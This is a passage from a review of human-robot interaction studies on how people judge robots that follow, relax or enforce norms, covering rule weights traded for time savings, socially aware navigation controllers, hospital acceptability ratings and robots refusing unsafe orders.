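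The program uses the user's choices to estimate a weight for each rule, which is the time saving at which the user would accept breaking it. If a user prefers a route that ignores one speed limit and saves 40 seconds, that rule's weight is at most 40 seconds. Thirty of the 31 users accepted at least one alternative, and users accepted an alternative in 44% of the interactions. The revised rules improved the robot's performance by 14% on average.

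So once they saw the consequences, nearly all of these people didn't want the robot to strictly follow rules they had written. But their rules were about traffic in a workplace, where a detour mainly wastes time, and Wilde and colleagues exclude mandatory rules, such as safety regulations, from those that users might relax. The results don't show that the residents of a care home would trade their privacy for faster deliveries.

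Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, had 30 people walk past and around a real wheeled robot and rate its behaviour, for 320 runs in total. The robot used eight controllers, and the participants didn't know which was which. Some controllers only avoided obstacles, while others also applied a penalty for disturbing people, for example by crossing just in front of them. After correction for the number of comparisons, only one difference in the ratings was statistically significant, so there is little evidence that the penalties made the robot more acceptable. But the robot never moved faster than 0.6 metres per second, about half of walking pace, so even the controllers without these penalties may not have bothered anyone much.

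In *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), physicians at Sant'Andrea Hospital watched ten videos of a robot whose planner took people into account and gave it an average acceptability rating of about 82%. They rated only this system, so the results don't show how much the planner contributed to that rating.

People also judge a robot by *how* it keeps a norm. *When Robots Say No* (2025) gave 54 people, with a mean age of 22, ten short stories in which someone gives a robot an unsafe order. The robot either obeyed, refused and expressed concern for the people who might get hurt, or refused and proposed a safer alternative. Participants judged the refusal with an alternative safest and the refusal that expressed concern most empathetic. A test of compliance with "do not carry out unsafe orders" would give both refusals the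 same score. A planner can search for a safer alternative, while a bare veto can only block the order.

None of these studies had people judge the same robot on the same tasks both with and without a norm as a hard constraint. Trepella and colleagues came closest, but their social costs were soft. Their set-up would allow the comparison with just one more controller, which would keep the robot at least 45 centimetres from people, the limit of what personal-space researchers call the intimate zone. In a narrow passage, that robot would sometimes have to stop and wait, and the ratings would show whether people prefer this to a robot that squeezes past.
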